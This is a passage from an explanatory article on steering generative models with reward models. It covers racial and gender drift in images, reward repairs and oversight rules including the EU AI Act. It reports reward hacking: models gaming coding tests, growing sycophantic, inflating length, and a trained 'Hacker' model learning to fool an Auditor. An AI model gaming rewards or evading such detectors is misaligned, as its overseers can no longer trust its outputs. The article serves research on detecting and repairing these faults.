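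PickScore and the aesthetic predictor don't fit the pattern, because both lowered the White share, the aesthetic predictor from 62 to 44 per cent. The aesthetic predictor's result agrees loosely with Xu's audit, in which the same predictor gave darker skin higher scores on computer-generated faces. PickScore was the worst of the five for sexualised images but caused no drift towards White subjects, so a team that checks for one kind of bias learns little about the other.

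The rates for the smaller groups call for some caution. The search was meant to produce equal numbers but ended with 1,114 White, 461 Black, 147 Asian and 78 Latino subjects. With only 78 pictures, a rate of 33 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

Gender moved too, though not always along with race:

| Reward | Women became men | Men became women |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 38.6% | 9.6% |
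| CLIP | 25.8% | 13.4% |
| HPS | 16.2% | 12.6% |
| PickScore | 11.1% | 11.9% |
| Incompression (neutral) | 8.8% | 3.1% |

HPS, which had the strongest effect on race, changed gender almost equally in both directions. According to the supplement, eight of the 15 occupation phrases have a slot for "her" or "his", as in a chef cooking in her kitchen. If the pronouns stayed in during steering, as seems likely from the template, steering changed some images from women to men even though the prompt said "her".

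### What the scores explain

To find out why the people changed, the researchers scored existing pictures without any steering. They used three collections of matched pictures that differ mainly in race or gender, one of faces and two of people at work or in other settings. They tested PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, CLIP and VQAScore. For each combination of reward, collection and prompt they fitted the equation

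score = β₀ + β₁ · race + β₂ · gender + β₃ · (race × gender) + error,

after rescaling the scores to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If a reward measured only image quality, β₁, β₂ and β₃ should all be near zero.

HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest and pictures of Asian people lowest, both for flattering prompts and for unflattering ones such as "a photo of a dishonest person". Their preference therefore doesn't depend on linking White people with good qualities, and it would also affect a plain prompt about a doctor. This fits the large drift under both rewards. VQAScore ranked pictures of White people highest for positive descriptions but much lower for negative ones, so an audit using only positive prompts would wrongly suggest a general preference.

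Scores on matched pictures predict small shifts less well than large ones. PickScore also gave slightly higher scores to pictures of White people in these tests, yet steering by it lowered their share of the samples.

Of the 30 prompts with the largest reward gaps between women and men, an average of 27.4 named an occupation. These gaps correlated with the share of women in each occupation, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The rewards tended to score male faces higher for jobs that mostly men hold and female faces higher for jobs that mostly women hold. However, they still scored men higher in many occupations with a female majority, while they did not score women higher in occupations with a male majority. The gaps were smaller in pictures with uniforms and workplace backgrounds, perhaps because these gave the reward other evidence of the occupation.

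A reward that reflects a real-world imbalance can still make steered samples unrealistic, because steering multiplies the reward's preference by the base model's own and so counts the imbalance more than once. Suppose 80 per cent of the people in an occupation are men, which is odds of 4 to 1. The base model reproduces these odds, and the reward scores samples of men higher than samples of women by their logarithm, log 4. Exact steering at strength λ = 1 multiplies the base model's odds by another 4, which gives 16 to 1, or 94 per cent men. At λ = 2 it gives 98 per cent.

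### How far the results reach

A generated person has no actual race or gender, so the labels record only which group's portraits are most similar to the image, as measured by CLIP's image network. Abdel Magid and colleagues stress that this is perceived similarity. They tried classifying skin tone instead, but lighting and shading changed the estimates too much, and skin tone leaves out features such as hair texture. Grading sexual content has a similar weakness, because what counts as inappropriate varies between communities and a classifier may flag some bodies more readily than others.

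A more specific worry is that CLIP is used in the labelling and was also one of the rewards, while two others, HPS and PickScore, are fine-tuned versions of it. Steering might therefore change features that a CLIP network detects but people barely see, and the classifier would then assign a different race label that a viewer would dispute. The published examples show obvious changes, but the researchers chose which examples to publish. Having people label a few hundred pairs of images, without knowing which image in each pair was steered, would show how often this happens.

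The study also covers only one steering method, run on fast image models at one strength per reward. The default weights ranged from 0.01 for CLIP to 5 for HPS, and the scores have different scales, so the results may differ between rewards partly because some were applied more strongly. Noise optimisation has no built-in stopping point. Best-of-n with the same reward should usually cause a smaller shift, because it can raise a group's share at most n-fold.

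A result at one steering strength may not hold at another. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that the demographic mix of people in the images can change with the guidance scale, the setting that controls how strongly an image model follows its prompt. The same may happen when steering by a reward, so a team should repeat the count at every strength it might use. This takes a lot of computation because each combination of prompt, strength and random seed needs a complete generation. To reduce it, the paper uses a smaller model that learns how demographic attributes emerge during generation and estimates the mix at other settings.

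Some of the matched pairs of pictures also differed in earrings, facial hair or background, and some prompts may have been unlike anything in the rewards' training data. Any single score gap could come from these problems, but gaps that appear across collections are harder to explain by chance.

Results for one reward and set of prompts can't be assumed to hold for another. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* also steers PixArt-α with ReNO, but uses HPSv2.1 as the reward and prompts for a face. Among 300 images, 61 faces changed from male to female and 3 from female to male, and nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. These shifts are the opposite of those ImageReward produced in images of doctors and pilots. The classifier labelled every face White both before and after steering, so these prompts could not have revealed a drift in race.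 A check therefore needs unsteered images of every group it is meant to protect.

### Preference tuning in video models

*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), which studied training rather than steering, found that the direction of the bias can differ even between two versions of the same reward. The study further trained a video model to score well on one of three rewards. The test prompts named a person's ethnicity and one of 42 activities, such as baking or driving, but not a gender. Three vision-language models then labelled the people in the videos by gender and ethnicity. In a sample of 400 videos, their labels matched the majority of human annotators in 99 per cent of videos for gender and 83 per cent for ethnicity.

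The original model showed a man in about 90 per cent of videos. Training with HPSv2.0 raised this to about 96 per cent, while HPSv2.1 lowered it to about 61 and PickScore to about 69. These percentages are calculated from the study's gender scores. On matched images, HPSv2.0 had scored men 0.60 standard deviations higher than women, while HPSv2.1 and PickScore had scored women higher by only 0.10 and 0.12. Each reward shifted the videos toward the gender it scored higher, but the size of the score gap poorly predicted the size of the shift. A reward that shows only a small gap in an audit can therefore still change the output a lot.

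The original model's videos had little ethnic diversity when the prompts named no ethnicity. The chance that two random videos showed people from different groups was 0.14, while an even mix of the seven groups would give 0.86. After training it was between 0.10 and 0.15, but it started so low that the rewards could not have reduced it much.

Cai and colleagues chose not to train a neutral reward, arguing that it would only reinforce the imbalance already in the video model. That claim is too strong for exact steering, where a reward that scores men and women equally leaves their proportions unchanged, as in the surgeon example. The imbalance grows only if the model's pictures of men tend to score higher for some other reason, which can easily happen.

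### How a fair reward amplifies a bias

Here, a reward is fair towards a trait if it gives the same score to any two outputs that differ only in that trait. Steering by such a reward can still make the trait more common if the base model's higher-quality outputs have it more often.

Take a base model in which 20 per cent of outputs carry some trait, and suppose those outputs are always the best ones. The reward measures quality correctly and ignores the trait. Best-of-n returns an output with the trait whenever at least one of the n candidates has it, which happens with probability

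1 − 0.8ⁿ.

If 20 per cent of unsteered samples have a trait, the chance that at least one of n independent samples has it is 20 per cent for n = 1, 59 per cent for n = 4 and 97 per cent for n = 16. The trait could be a style of lighting, a brand name in a text or the apparent race of the person shown.

The same arithmetic can almost remove a group from the output, even when the reward correctly penalizes visible flaws. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's portraits show people from a group that it draws badly, with distorted hands or blurred faces, so these portraits always score lowest. Best-of-4 then returns one only if all four candidates show the group, which happens with probability 0.2⁴, or about once in 600 requests.

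Real correlations are weaker, but strong steering can still make a trait much more common. If rewards for outputs with and without the trait are normally distributed with the same variance, and the mean is higher by δ for outputs with the trait, then exact steering multiplies the odds of the trait by exp(λδ). With δ = 0.5, a trait in 20 per cent of outputs rises to 29 per cent at λ = 1, 40 per cent at λ = 2 and 65 per cent at λ = 4. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) confirms in experiments with language models that best-of-n can amplify a trait that correlates with quality, even when the reward model does not favour the trait itself.

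An audit with matched pairs would not find this problem, because the two outputs in a valid pair have the same quality. The team has to look at the base model's ordinary outputs. It can generate a few thousand without steering, label each by group and score them all. For each prompt, it can then compare each group's share of the highest-scoring outputs with its share of all outputs. If a group makes up 20 per cent of all outputs but 5 per cent of the top tenth, best-of-10 will show it far too rarely. Matched pairs then help to find the cause. A gap in the pairs as well suggests that the reward is biased, while a gap only in the ordinary outputs suggests that the base model draws some groups better than others.

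Both causes may be at work in the results of Abdel Magid and colleagues. If their three image models draw White people more convincingly, steering by even a fair measure of quality would shift samples towards White subjects. The matched pictures suggest that HPS and ImageReward also favour White subjects independently of quality, but this evidence isn't conclusive, because all the pictures are computer-generated and the generators may also have drawn some groups better. The Incompression control can't separate the two causes, since it measures neither image quality nor anything about the people shown. A better control would be a reward that measures quality but wasn't trained on human preferences, such as ARNIQA, which the researchers mention and which scores an image by the distortions it contains. If steering by ARNIQA also turned most non-White subjects White, much of the drift would come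 from the image models.

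## Repairing a faulty reward

Once a team has traced a fault to the reward, it can add other rewards, add a rule about valid outputs, remove signals inside the reward model, train a detector for exploits, or subtract a term for a known bias. Most of the evidence on these repairs comes from reinforcement learning. The theory also applies to steering, but the measured effects may differ because training often moves the model much further from its starting point than best-of-n does.

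### Combining several rewards

The simplest repair steers by a weighted sum, r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂. Exact steering then gives each output a probability proportional to

p(x) · exp(λw₁ · r₁(x)) · exp(λw₂ · r₂(x)).

If the two rewards nearly agree, adding them with weights of 1 has almost the same effect as doubling λ. The weights should therefore add up to 1, or the repaired reward will steer more strongly than the old one.

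Averaging helps when the rewards make different mistakes. Suppose each of k rewards equals the true value plus an error, the errors have the same variance as the true value, and any two errors have correlation ρ. By the winner's-curse formula, the share of the apparent gain that is real is

1 / (1 + (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k).

This is 50 per cent for one reward and 83 per cent for five rewards with unrelated errors. If the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, it is 63 per cent for five rewards and cannot exceed 67 per cent, however many rewards are used.

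Developers usually train the reward models in an ensemble separately but on the same preference data, so the models' errors tend to correlate. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an experiment by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, who ran best-of-n with a single reward model and with an ensemble. A language-model judge rated the ensemble's choices significantly better, but exploits that worked on all the models, such as overlong summaries, persisted.

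Taking the lowest score instead of the average protects better against an error in one reward. If three rewards score output A at 9, −1 and −1 and output B at 2, 2 and 2, A has the higher average but B has the higher minimum. The rewards must use comparable scales, and the minimum doesn't help if all three scores for A are too high.

Rewards for images can also conflict. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained an image model on the CLIP score alone. After 400 steps, CLIP had risen by 7.3 per cent, while two human-preference scores, HPS and HP, had fallen by 2.8 and 4.4 per cent. They argue that a weighted sum of rewards doesn't prevent reward hacking, because the usual loss subtracts the sum from the same constant target for every prompt, although the highest achievable score varies by prompt. The constant can't be the cause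 in the loss as they write it, because it doesn't affect the gradient. But training on a weighted sum does keep trying to raise the score after a prompt has reached its highest achievable score, and further gains may then come only from exploiting flaws in the rewards.

Their method generates a batch of images for each prompt and trains the model towards those that no other image in the batch beats on all the rewards. People preferred its results in nearly 80 per cent of comparisons, but only 17 per cent of its images beat the baseline on all four rewards at once, which an average would not show. A team can use the same idea in best-of-n without training, by discarding every candidate that another beats on all rewards and choosing among the rest.

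In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), training on the GenEval benchmark produced pictures with simplified compositions and missing backgrounds. Adding HPS as a second reward brought back richer scenes and delayed these shortcuts, but they could still take over if training went on long enough. A second reward therefore raises the maximum safe strength, but a team still has to find that maximum.

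### Adding a validity term

Some faulty outputs break a rule that a program can check. Many molecule generators write molecules as SMILES strings, a text notation with its own grammar, and a search for high scores can produce strings that describe no molecule. *On the Design Space of Discrete Diffusion Online Adaptation for Molecular Optimization* (2026) compared penalties of 0, 1, 3, 5 and 7 points for invalid strings while adapting a generator to a reward. Without a penalty, the strings' grammar broke down, and every nonzero penalty restored it. A penalty of 5 was the best compromise, since 1 and 3 gave slightly better top molecules but fewer valid ones.

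Steering at sampling time can avoid this trade-off when it scores finished outputs, because the program can discard the invalid ones. This is equivalent to an infinite penalty and leaves the relative odds of the valid outputs unchanged. It is harder for methods that score unfinished molecules. *Reward-Guided Discrete Diffusion via Clean-Sample Markov Chain* (2026) points out that changing a single element can make the whole molecule invalid and reduce its reward to zero, so a guess at the finished molecule may be useless. The paper's method uses only the rewards of finished molecules, and it reached the highest reward in all four of the paper's test settings.

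A validity rule catches only the faults its designers anticipated. In *Discovery of Sustainable Refrigerants through Physics-Informed RL Fine-Tuning of Sequence Models* (2025), the reward included one point for a valid string. As training moved the model away from its starting distribution, it began to produce radicals, molecules with unpaired electrons, which had good predicted properties but would be very unstable in practice. The researchers then changed the rule to count radicals as invalid. *Guiding Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning for Stable Molecule Generation* (2025) found a similar gap in a reward that checks whether every atom has the right number of bonds. That reward produced molecules with high chemical validity but was less effective at producing physically meaningful structures.

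### Suppressing features inside the reward model

Many reward models for text prefer answers with headings, bold type and bullet points. RM-Bench, a benchmark of answer pairs, has a "Hard" part in which the wrong answer has the more attractive style. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, even the benchmark's top-ranked model chose the correct answer in 46.6 per cent of those pairs, which is worse than guessing.

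Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, reduce this bias without retraining the reward model. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a model's internal activity into a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. Their method has four steps:

1. Generate 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with formatting marks and one in plain text.
2. Measure how much more active each feature is on the formatted version.
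3. Select the ten features for which this difference is largest and most consistent across the pairs.
4. Set those features to zero whenever the reward model scores an answer, and translate the result back into the model's internal activity.

Most of the formatting features were in the second to fourth layers, where a model mainly processes surface patterns. Across six reward models built on Llama 3.1, the method raised accuracy on the Hard part by 7.3 points on average, while overall performance stayed about the same.

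Because SteerRM acts while the reward model computes a score, a team could use it in steering straight away, provided that someone has trained a sparse autoencoder for the same family of models. At the layers Sun and colleagues used, passing the reward model's activations through the autoencoder shifted scores by 0.65 to 1.14 points even when they removed no features. This would add noise to the choice between answers only if the shift differed from one answer to another. Their main results come from fixed pairs of answers, so they don't show what a search for high scores would find in the edited reward.

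### Training against an adversary

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin et al., 2026) looks for exploits that no one has identified yet by training two models against each other while the reward model stays fixed. The Hacker is a language model that learns to write answers with high scores. The Auditor is a small network that uses the reward model's internal activity to estimate the probability A that an answer is genuinely good. The Hacker also earns reward for fooling the Auditor, so both improve.

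The Auditor needs examples of exploits, and a high score alone doesn't identify one. Beigi and colleagues therefore keep a Hacker answer as an example only if it beats the answer people preferred by the reward model's score and also differs from the rejected answer in an unusual direction inside the reward model. After this stage they freeze the Auditor and train a new language model on the reward

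r(x) · A(x)^γ,

where γ sets how strongly suspicion lowers the score. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Sycophancy and helpfulness come from one experiment, and length and test-gaming from two others.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length (tokens) | Gamed coding tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| Original reward | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
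| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

The ensemble reduced all three kinds of exploit but lost much of the gain in helpfulness. The Auditor kept nearly all of that gain, although the model still gamed almost a fifth of the coding tests.

All of these figures come from training. The product r · A^γ is itself a reward, so it would also work in best-of-n, but only if scores are positive. An answer with r = −3 and A = 0.1 gets −0.3 at γ = 1, so the Auditor's suspicion would raise its score. Reward models often give negative scores, which a team would have to shift first. The team could instead add κ · log A to the reward, where κ is a positive weight. Under exact steering, this multiplies an output's weight by A^(λκ). Gradient guidance adds the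 risk that the sampler finds tiny changes that fool both the Auditor and the reward. The Hacker never tried such changes, since it could only write text.

The exploits were also connected. A Hacker that Beigi and colleagues trained only on coding tasks became 22.5 per cent more sycophantic, although nothing rewarded it for that. This suggests that repairing one bias may affect others.

### Subtracting a known bias

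If a reward favours long answers, the obvious repair is to subtract a penalty for length. *Reward Bias Substitution*, by Max Lamparth, Daniel Fein and colleagues, tests what else such a penalty changes. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from a Skywork reward model, using a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to each prompt. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and ran each setting with four random seeds.

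To measure confidence, they asked the trained models open factual questions from TriviaQA and had each model state the probability that its answer was right. They also checked general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
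| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers and left the multiple-choice results intact, but it made the model less accurate on open questions and more overconfident. Training without the penalty caused neither problem, so the penalty must be the cause. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the reward model scores confident answers higher, and that limiting length discourages the hedging that would have lowered the model's confidence. They did not test this mechanism directly.

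Overconfidence, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, and 15 of those points came from the fall in accuracy. Accuracy also varied widely across the four runs with the strongest penalty, with a 95 per cent interval of 29 to 52 per cent. It is therefore clearer that the penalty did harm than that it replaced one bias with another.

### Possible outcomes of a repair

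Lamparth and colleagues classify repairs by comparing the fully steered outputs before and after the repair. They check whether the average true value changed and whether any unwanted trait changed besides the one the repair was meant to reduce.

| Average true value | No other unwanted trait changes | Another unwanted trait changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Contaminated success |
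| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The length penalty is classed as harmful substitution. Overcorrection can happen because the penalty is too large, in which case a smaller one would help, or because the penalized trait carries real information. For example, some questions need a long answer, and a reward that ignores length will handle them badly. A contaminated success is easy to mistake for a clean one because the outputs do improve on average.

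### Why an audit set cannot certify a repair

The central theorem of *Reward Bias Substitution* is that no score computed on a fixed audit set can distinguish between successful repair, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection, even if the auditor knows the true value of every output in the set. An audit set shows how the reward scores certain outputs, but the result of steering also depends on which traits occur together in the base model's outputs, and the same reward can be used with many base models.

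A small example adapted from the proof shows how this works. Each answer has a length L, a confidence C and a quality Q. The true value is Q, the faulty reward is L + C + Q, and the repair removes L, leaving C + Q. Under the base model, each trait follows a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1. Confidence and quality are unrelated, but length has correlation a with confidence and b with quality.

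Exact steering by a sum of traits raises the average of each trait by λ times the sum of its correlations with the traits in the reward, counting its correlation with itself as 1. Average quality is therefore λ(1 + b) before the repair and λ afterwards, a change of −λb. In the same way, average confidence changes by −λa. At λ = 1, four base models give four different outcomes:

| a (length and confidence) | b (length and quality) | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
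|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful repair |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit set, both rewards and the true value are the same in all four cases, so every possible audit score is the same. Removing the reward for length helps in the first row, where longer answers tend to be worse, but it removes some of the push towards quality in the last row, where longer answers tend to be better.

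The published proof uses a positive correlation between length and confidence, so confidence falls in the cases where it changes. This fall still counts as substitution, because the definition includes any change in another unwanted trait, even a welcome one. The labels should therefore always include the direction of the change.

Audits can still be useful despite the theorem. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which Xueru Wen and colleagues compared ten reward models and found a rank correlation of 0.75 between benchmark accuracy and results under best-of-n. The theorem also requires an audit set that differs from the base model's own outputs. If the set is a random sample of those outputs, a team can estimate the result of steering by reweighting the sample by exp(λ · r), though the estimate will miss outputs too rare to appear in the sample.

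Accuracy scores also don't reflect changes in the reward's scale. A repair that halves the spread of the rewards may leave every ranking unchanged, but at the same λ it also halves the steering strength. An apparent improvement may then come only from gentler steering, which the team could have achieved by lowering λ without the repair. Best-of-n doesn't have this problem because it uses only the ranking.

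### Thirty published repairs

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning and found none with enough evidence to show that its repair worked. In five, the true value fell in at least one setting, though in two of these the fall appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the methods. Another twelve reported better outputs after training or selection but didn't measure enough other traits to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen didn't measure the repair's separate effect on output quality. None of the 30 measured how confident the resulting outputs were. Readers therefore can't tell whether most of the repairs worked.

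The new tests used best-of-64, so they apply directly to steering at sampling time. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each of five reward models selected the answer it scored highest, before and after two repairs for length bias. One repair, by Zeyu Huang and colleagues, fits a curve of score against length over many prompts and subtracts it. It reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the average size rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, so the repair did not reduce the length bias that affects which answer is selected.

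The repair had mixed effects on quality. On general instructions, a judge that corrects for length slightly preferred the repaired choices for two reward models and the original choices for two others. On school mathematics, accuracy fell from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent for one model and changed by less than one percentage point for the other four.

The other repair removes the direction inside the reward model that separates long answers from short ones. It brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five models on general instructions. The judge preferred its choices for four of them, but for the fifth it won only 46.2 per cent of comparisons. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues developed this repair in earlier work, so they were testing their own method against a competitor. They also ran Huang and colleagues' method at its default setting, without tuning it for each reward model.

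### Testing a repair on steered samples

*Reward Bias Substitution* also proves that measuring the true value and the other traits on steered outputs, before and after the repair, is enough to tell the outcomes apart. This follows almost directly from how it defines them, but it gives a practical test. The paper recommends best-of-n or a short training run, and best-of-n is much easier to set up. A team that wants to use a repaired reward could proceed as follows:

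1. **List the traits to measure.** For text, the paper recommends at least length, confidence and sycophancy. For images, the list might include fit to the prompt, sexual content, and the apparent race, gender and age of the people shown.
2. **Draw one set of candidates**, for example 64 for each of 500 prompts, and score them with both the old and the repaired reward. Both rewards then choose from the same outputs, so no further generation is necessary.
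3. **Compare three groups:** random candidates, the old reward's choices and the repaired reward's choices. Measure every trait in each group, and have people or a checkable test judge the true value. The judge shouldn't share the reward's training data.
4. **Look at each trait separately.** With 500 prompts, a change of about 6 percentage points in a common trait stands out from chance. If a team tests ten unrelated traits at the usual 5 per cent level, it has a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, so it should check any surprising change on new prompts.
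5. **Try a partial repair if the true value falls.** Subtract a quarter, half and three quarters of the penalty. If one of these beats the old reward, the full penalty was too large. If none does, the trait probably carries real information, and the team needs a different repair.
6. **Repeat the test with a base model from another family**, since the same repair can help one model and harm another.
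7. **Run the planned steering method at its planned strength.** Passing the test under best-of-64 isn't enough for gradient guidance, which can move much further from the base model. If the method uses λ or a guidance scale, first rescale the repaired reward so that its scores have the same spread as before.

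## Overseeing rewards: what can be prevented and what cannot

After a reward is repaired, someone can still put the old one back, which may take one line in a settings file. Raising the steering strength or switching to another base model is just as easy. Oversight means that people other than the one making such a change can find out about it, test it and stop it. They can use documentation, sign-off, limits on who may supply a reward, logs, and checks on finished outputs.

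### Writing down what the system optimises

Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, proposed that developers of reinforcement learning systems document their rewards in a form that outside auditors can examine and people can challenge in court. They argued that specifying a reward often amounts to a public policy decision. They had safety-critical uses in mind, and wanted regulators, standards bodies and civil society groups to read the documents.

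*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) turned the proposal into a six-part template. The template also covers systems that optimise something without reinforcement learning, so it can be adapted to steering. The table shows an adapted version for an imaginary photo service.

| Part | Question, adapted to steering | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs this, and since when? | Image team, version 3, since March |
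| Optimisation intent | What do we reward, and what do we only watch? | Reward: HPS. Watched: prompt fit, skin exposure, mix of people shown |
| Institutional interface | Who is affected besides the user, and how can they object? | People like those depicted; a complaints address |
| Implementation | Which base model, sampler and strength? | SDXL, best-of-8 |
| Evaluation | What did we test, and on what? | 500 prompts, with and without the reward |
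| System maintenance | What triggers a new review? | A new base model, n above 8, or a 5-point change in a watched measure |

The second part separates performance metrics, which are part of the reward, from oversight metrics, which the designers monitor but leave out of the reward. Oversight metrics serve as held-out measures, and writing them down makes it harder to add one to the reward later without noticing that it is no longer an independent check. The last part includes a changelog of what changed and why. Gilbert and colleagues regard the changelog as the key difference from earlier documentation such as model cards, which are short fact sheets about a trained model.

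"Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning" includes example reports for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, the game-playing system MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens and a traffic-control project, and invites others to contribute to a public collection. The questions in the BlenderBot 3 report include which outputs would compel the designers to take it offline and who could veto its public operation. The examples illustrate the format but do not test whether a report prevents failures. A voluntary template also mostly reaches developers who already want to be careful.

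Documentation of the base model matters for steering too, because tilts add up. If a developer has already tuned a model towards a reward at strength λ₁, and someone else steers it by the same reward at λ₂, the result is

p(x) · exp(λ₁ · r(x)) · exp(λ₂ · r(x)) = p(x) · exp((λ₁ + λ₂) · r(x)), up to rescaling.

In the worked example with outputs A, B and C, a strength of 1 gives an average true value of 0.29. If two people each apply a strength of 1 without knowing about the other, the average falls to 0.08.

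### Sign-off and logs

A reviewer should approve each combination of reward, base model, sampler and maximum strength, because the same reward can help with one base model and do harm with another. Three rewards, four base models and two samplers already make 24 combinations. A team can keep reviews manageable by offering fewer combinations.

A log should record the prompt, the random seed, the steering strength, and the exact versions of the reward, base model and sampler for every output. Since steering leaves the weights unchanged, an investigator with this record can usually regenerate the output without the reward and see what the reward changed. For best-of-n, it also helps to keep the losing candidates' scores. At four bytes each, the scores for a million requests with 16 candidates each take up 64 megabytes. Prompts are more sensitive because they can contain personal information,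 so the team needs a deletion date and a rule about who may read them.

### Limits on customers' rewards

A hosted service can offer only rewards it has tested, or let customers mix those rewards using their own weights. If it allows mixing, it should be careful with negative weights, because they reverse a reward. Banning them would stop a customer from turning a toxicity penalty into a search for poisons, as Urbina and colleagues did on purpose, but it would also stop an illustrator from asking for deliberately ugly pictures.

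If customers can supply their own rewards, a cap on λ alone does nothing, because they can multiply the reward by ten instead. The service also has to clip the scores to a fixed range from a to b. Exact steering can then make any output at most

exp(λ · (b − a))

times as common as it is under the base model, because the numerator of the tilt is at most exp(λb) and Z is at least exp(λa). With λ(b − a) = 3, the limit is about 20. Practical samplers can exceed it through approximation error.

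A cap on n has a similar loophole. A customer who makes 100 best-of-8 requests and keeps the best result has chosen from 800 candidates, so the service also needs a limit per account.

### Filters and human review

Steering can let more harmful outputs past a filter, even if the filter is as accurate as before. Suppose one output in 1,000 is harmful and the filter misses 1 per cent of harmful outputs. Then one output in 100,000 is harmful and gets through. If steering by a reward raises the harmful share to one half, the share that is harmful and gets through rises to one in 200.

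The filter's place in the process also matters. A filter that checks only the winner of a best-of-16 search misses a harmful winner 1 per cent of the time. If the program instead filters all 16 candidates and picks from the survivors, and all 16 are harmful, at least one survives about 15 per cent of the time, assuming independent errors. To block a customer who wants harmful outputs, the service should therefore check the winner once and refuse the request if it fails. Filtering every candidate makes more sense when the customer supplies the reward in good faith and any harmful outputs are accidental.

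Human reviewers who judge images one at a time can catch a distorted hand but not a change in the demographics of the people shown. Detecting such a change requires counting across many images, which need not take long when the change is large. Abdel Magid and colleagues found a drift from 62 to 95 per cent White under HPS. About 25 images with the reward and 25 without would usually be enough to show a drift of that size.

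### What the EU AI Act requires developers to write down

The European Union's AI Act puts part of the Reward Reports idea into law. Under Annex IV, the technical documentation for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, includes "what the system is designed to optimise for", along with the main design choices and the reasons for them. Annex XI has a nearly identical item for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks.

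If a high-risk system uses steering, the reward clearly belongs in the answer. But a provider could perhaps satisfy the wording with one sentence, such as "helpfulness, as estimated by a reward model". The item doesn't explicitly ask for the steering strength or the reward's known faults, although other parts of Annex IV cover testing and foreseeable risks.

The two annexes apply from different dates. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments left the wording of both annexes alone but postponed the high-risk rules:

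| Documentation | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Annex XI, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Annex XI, models already on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Annex IV, high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| Annex IV, AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

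As of December 2026, the Act does not yet require anyone to document the reward in a high-risk system. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, and it is unclear whether a new reward would count as a significant change. Smaller companies will be able to provide the same information on a simplified form.

Much steering falls outside these duties. The marked-up text in law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps the exclusion for AI developed and used solely for scientific research, which would usually cover a laboratory's molecule generator. Most image generators are not high-risk systems, so Annex IV doesn't apply to them either.

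The documentation also reaches few readers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers give the technical documentation for a general-purpose model to the Commission's AI Office on request. Developers who build on the model receive a separate document covering matters such as its intended tasks, integration and training data. The FAQ's list of what this document covers doesn't include what the model is designed to optimise for, which developers would need to know to avoid adding a tilt to a model that already has one.

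### Whether steering counts as modifying a model

Someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model can take on the duties of its provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

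For most models, the guidelines count only computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. Steering doesn't update parameters, so none of its computation counts. One of the Commission's examples is an image model with a billion parameters that took 200,000 hours to train on a type of graphics processor. Someone could steer that model for more than 67,000 hours on the same hardware, over a third of the training time, without coming any closer to the threshold.

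For larger models, the Commission uses a broader count of computation to decide whether a model is powerful enough to pose systemic risk. This count still excludes the training of separate reward models, but it includes the generation of private synthetic training data, even the samples the developer discards. Best-of-n sampling therefore counts once the selected outputs become training data. If a developer generates 100 outputs and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts.

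The criterion is only indicative, so a lawyer could argue that a reward that greatly changes a model's capabilities meets the underlying test. It seems more natural to read the test as excluding steering, because it concerns modified models and steering leaves the weights unchanged. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

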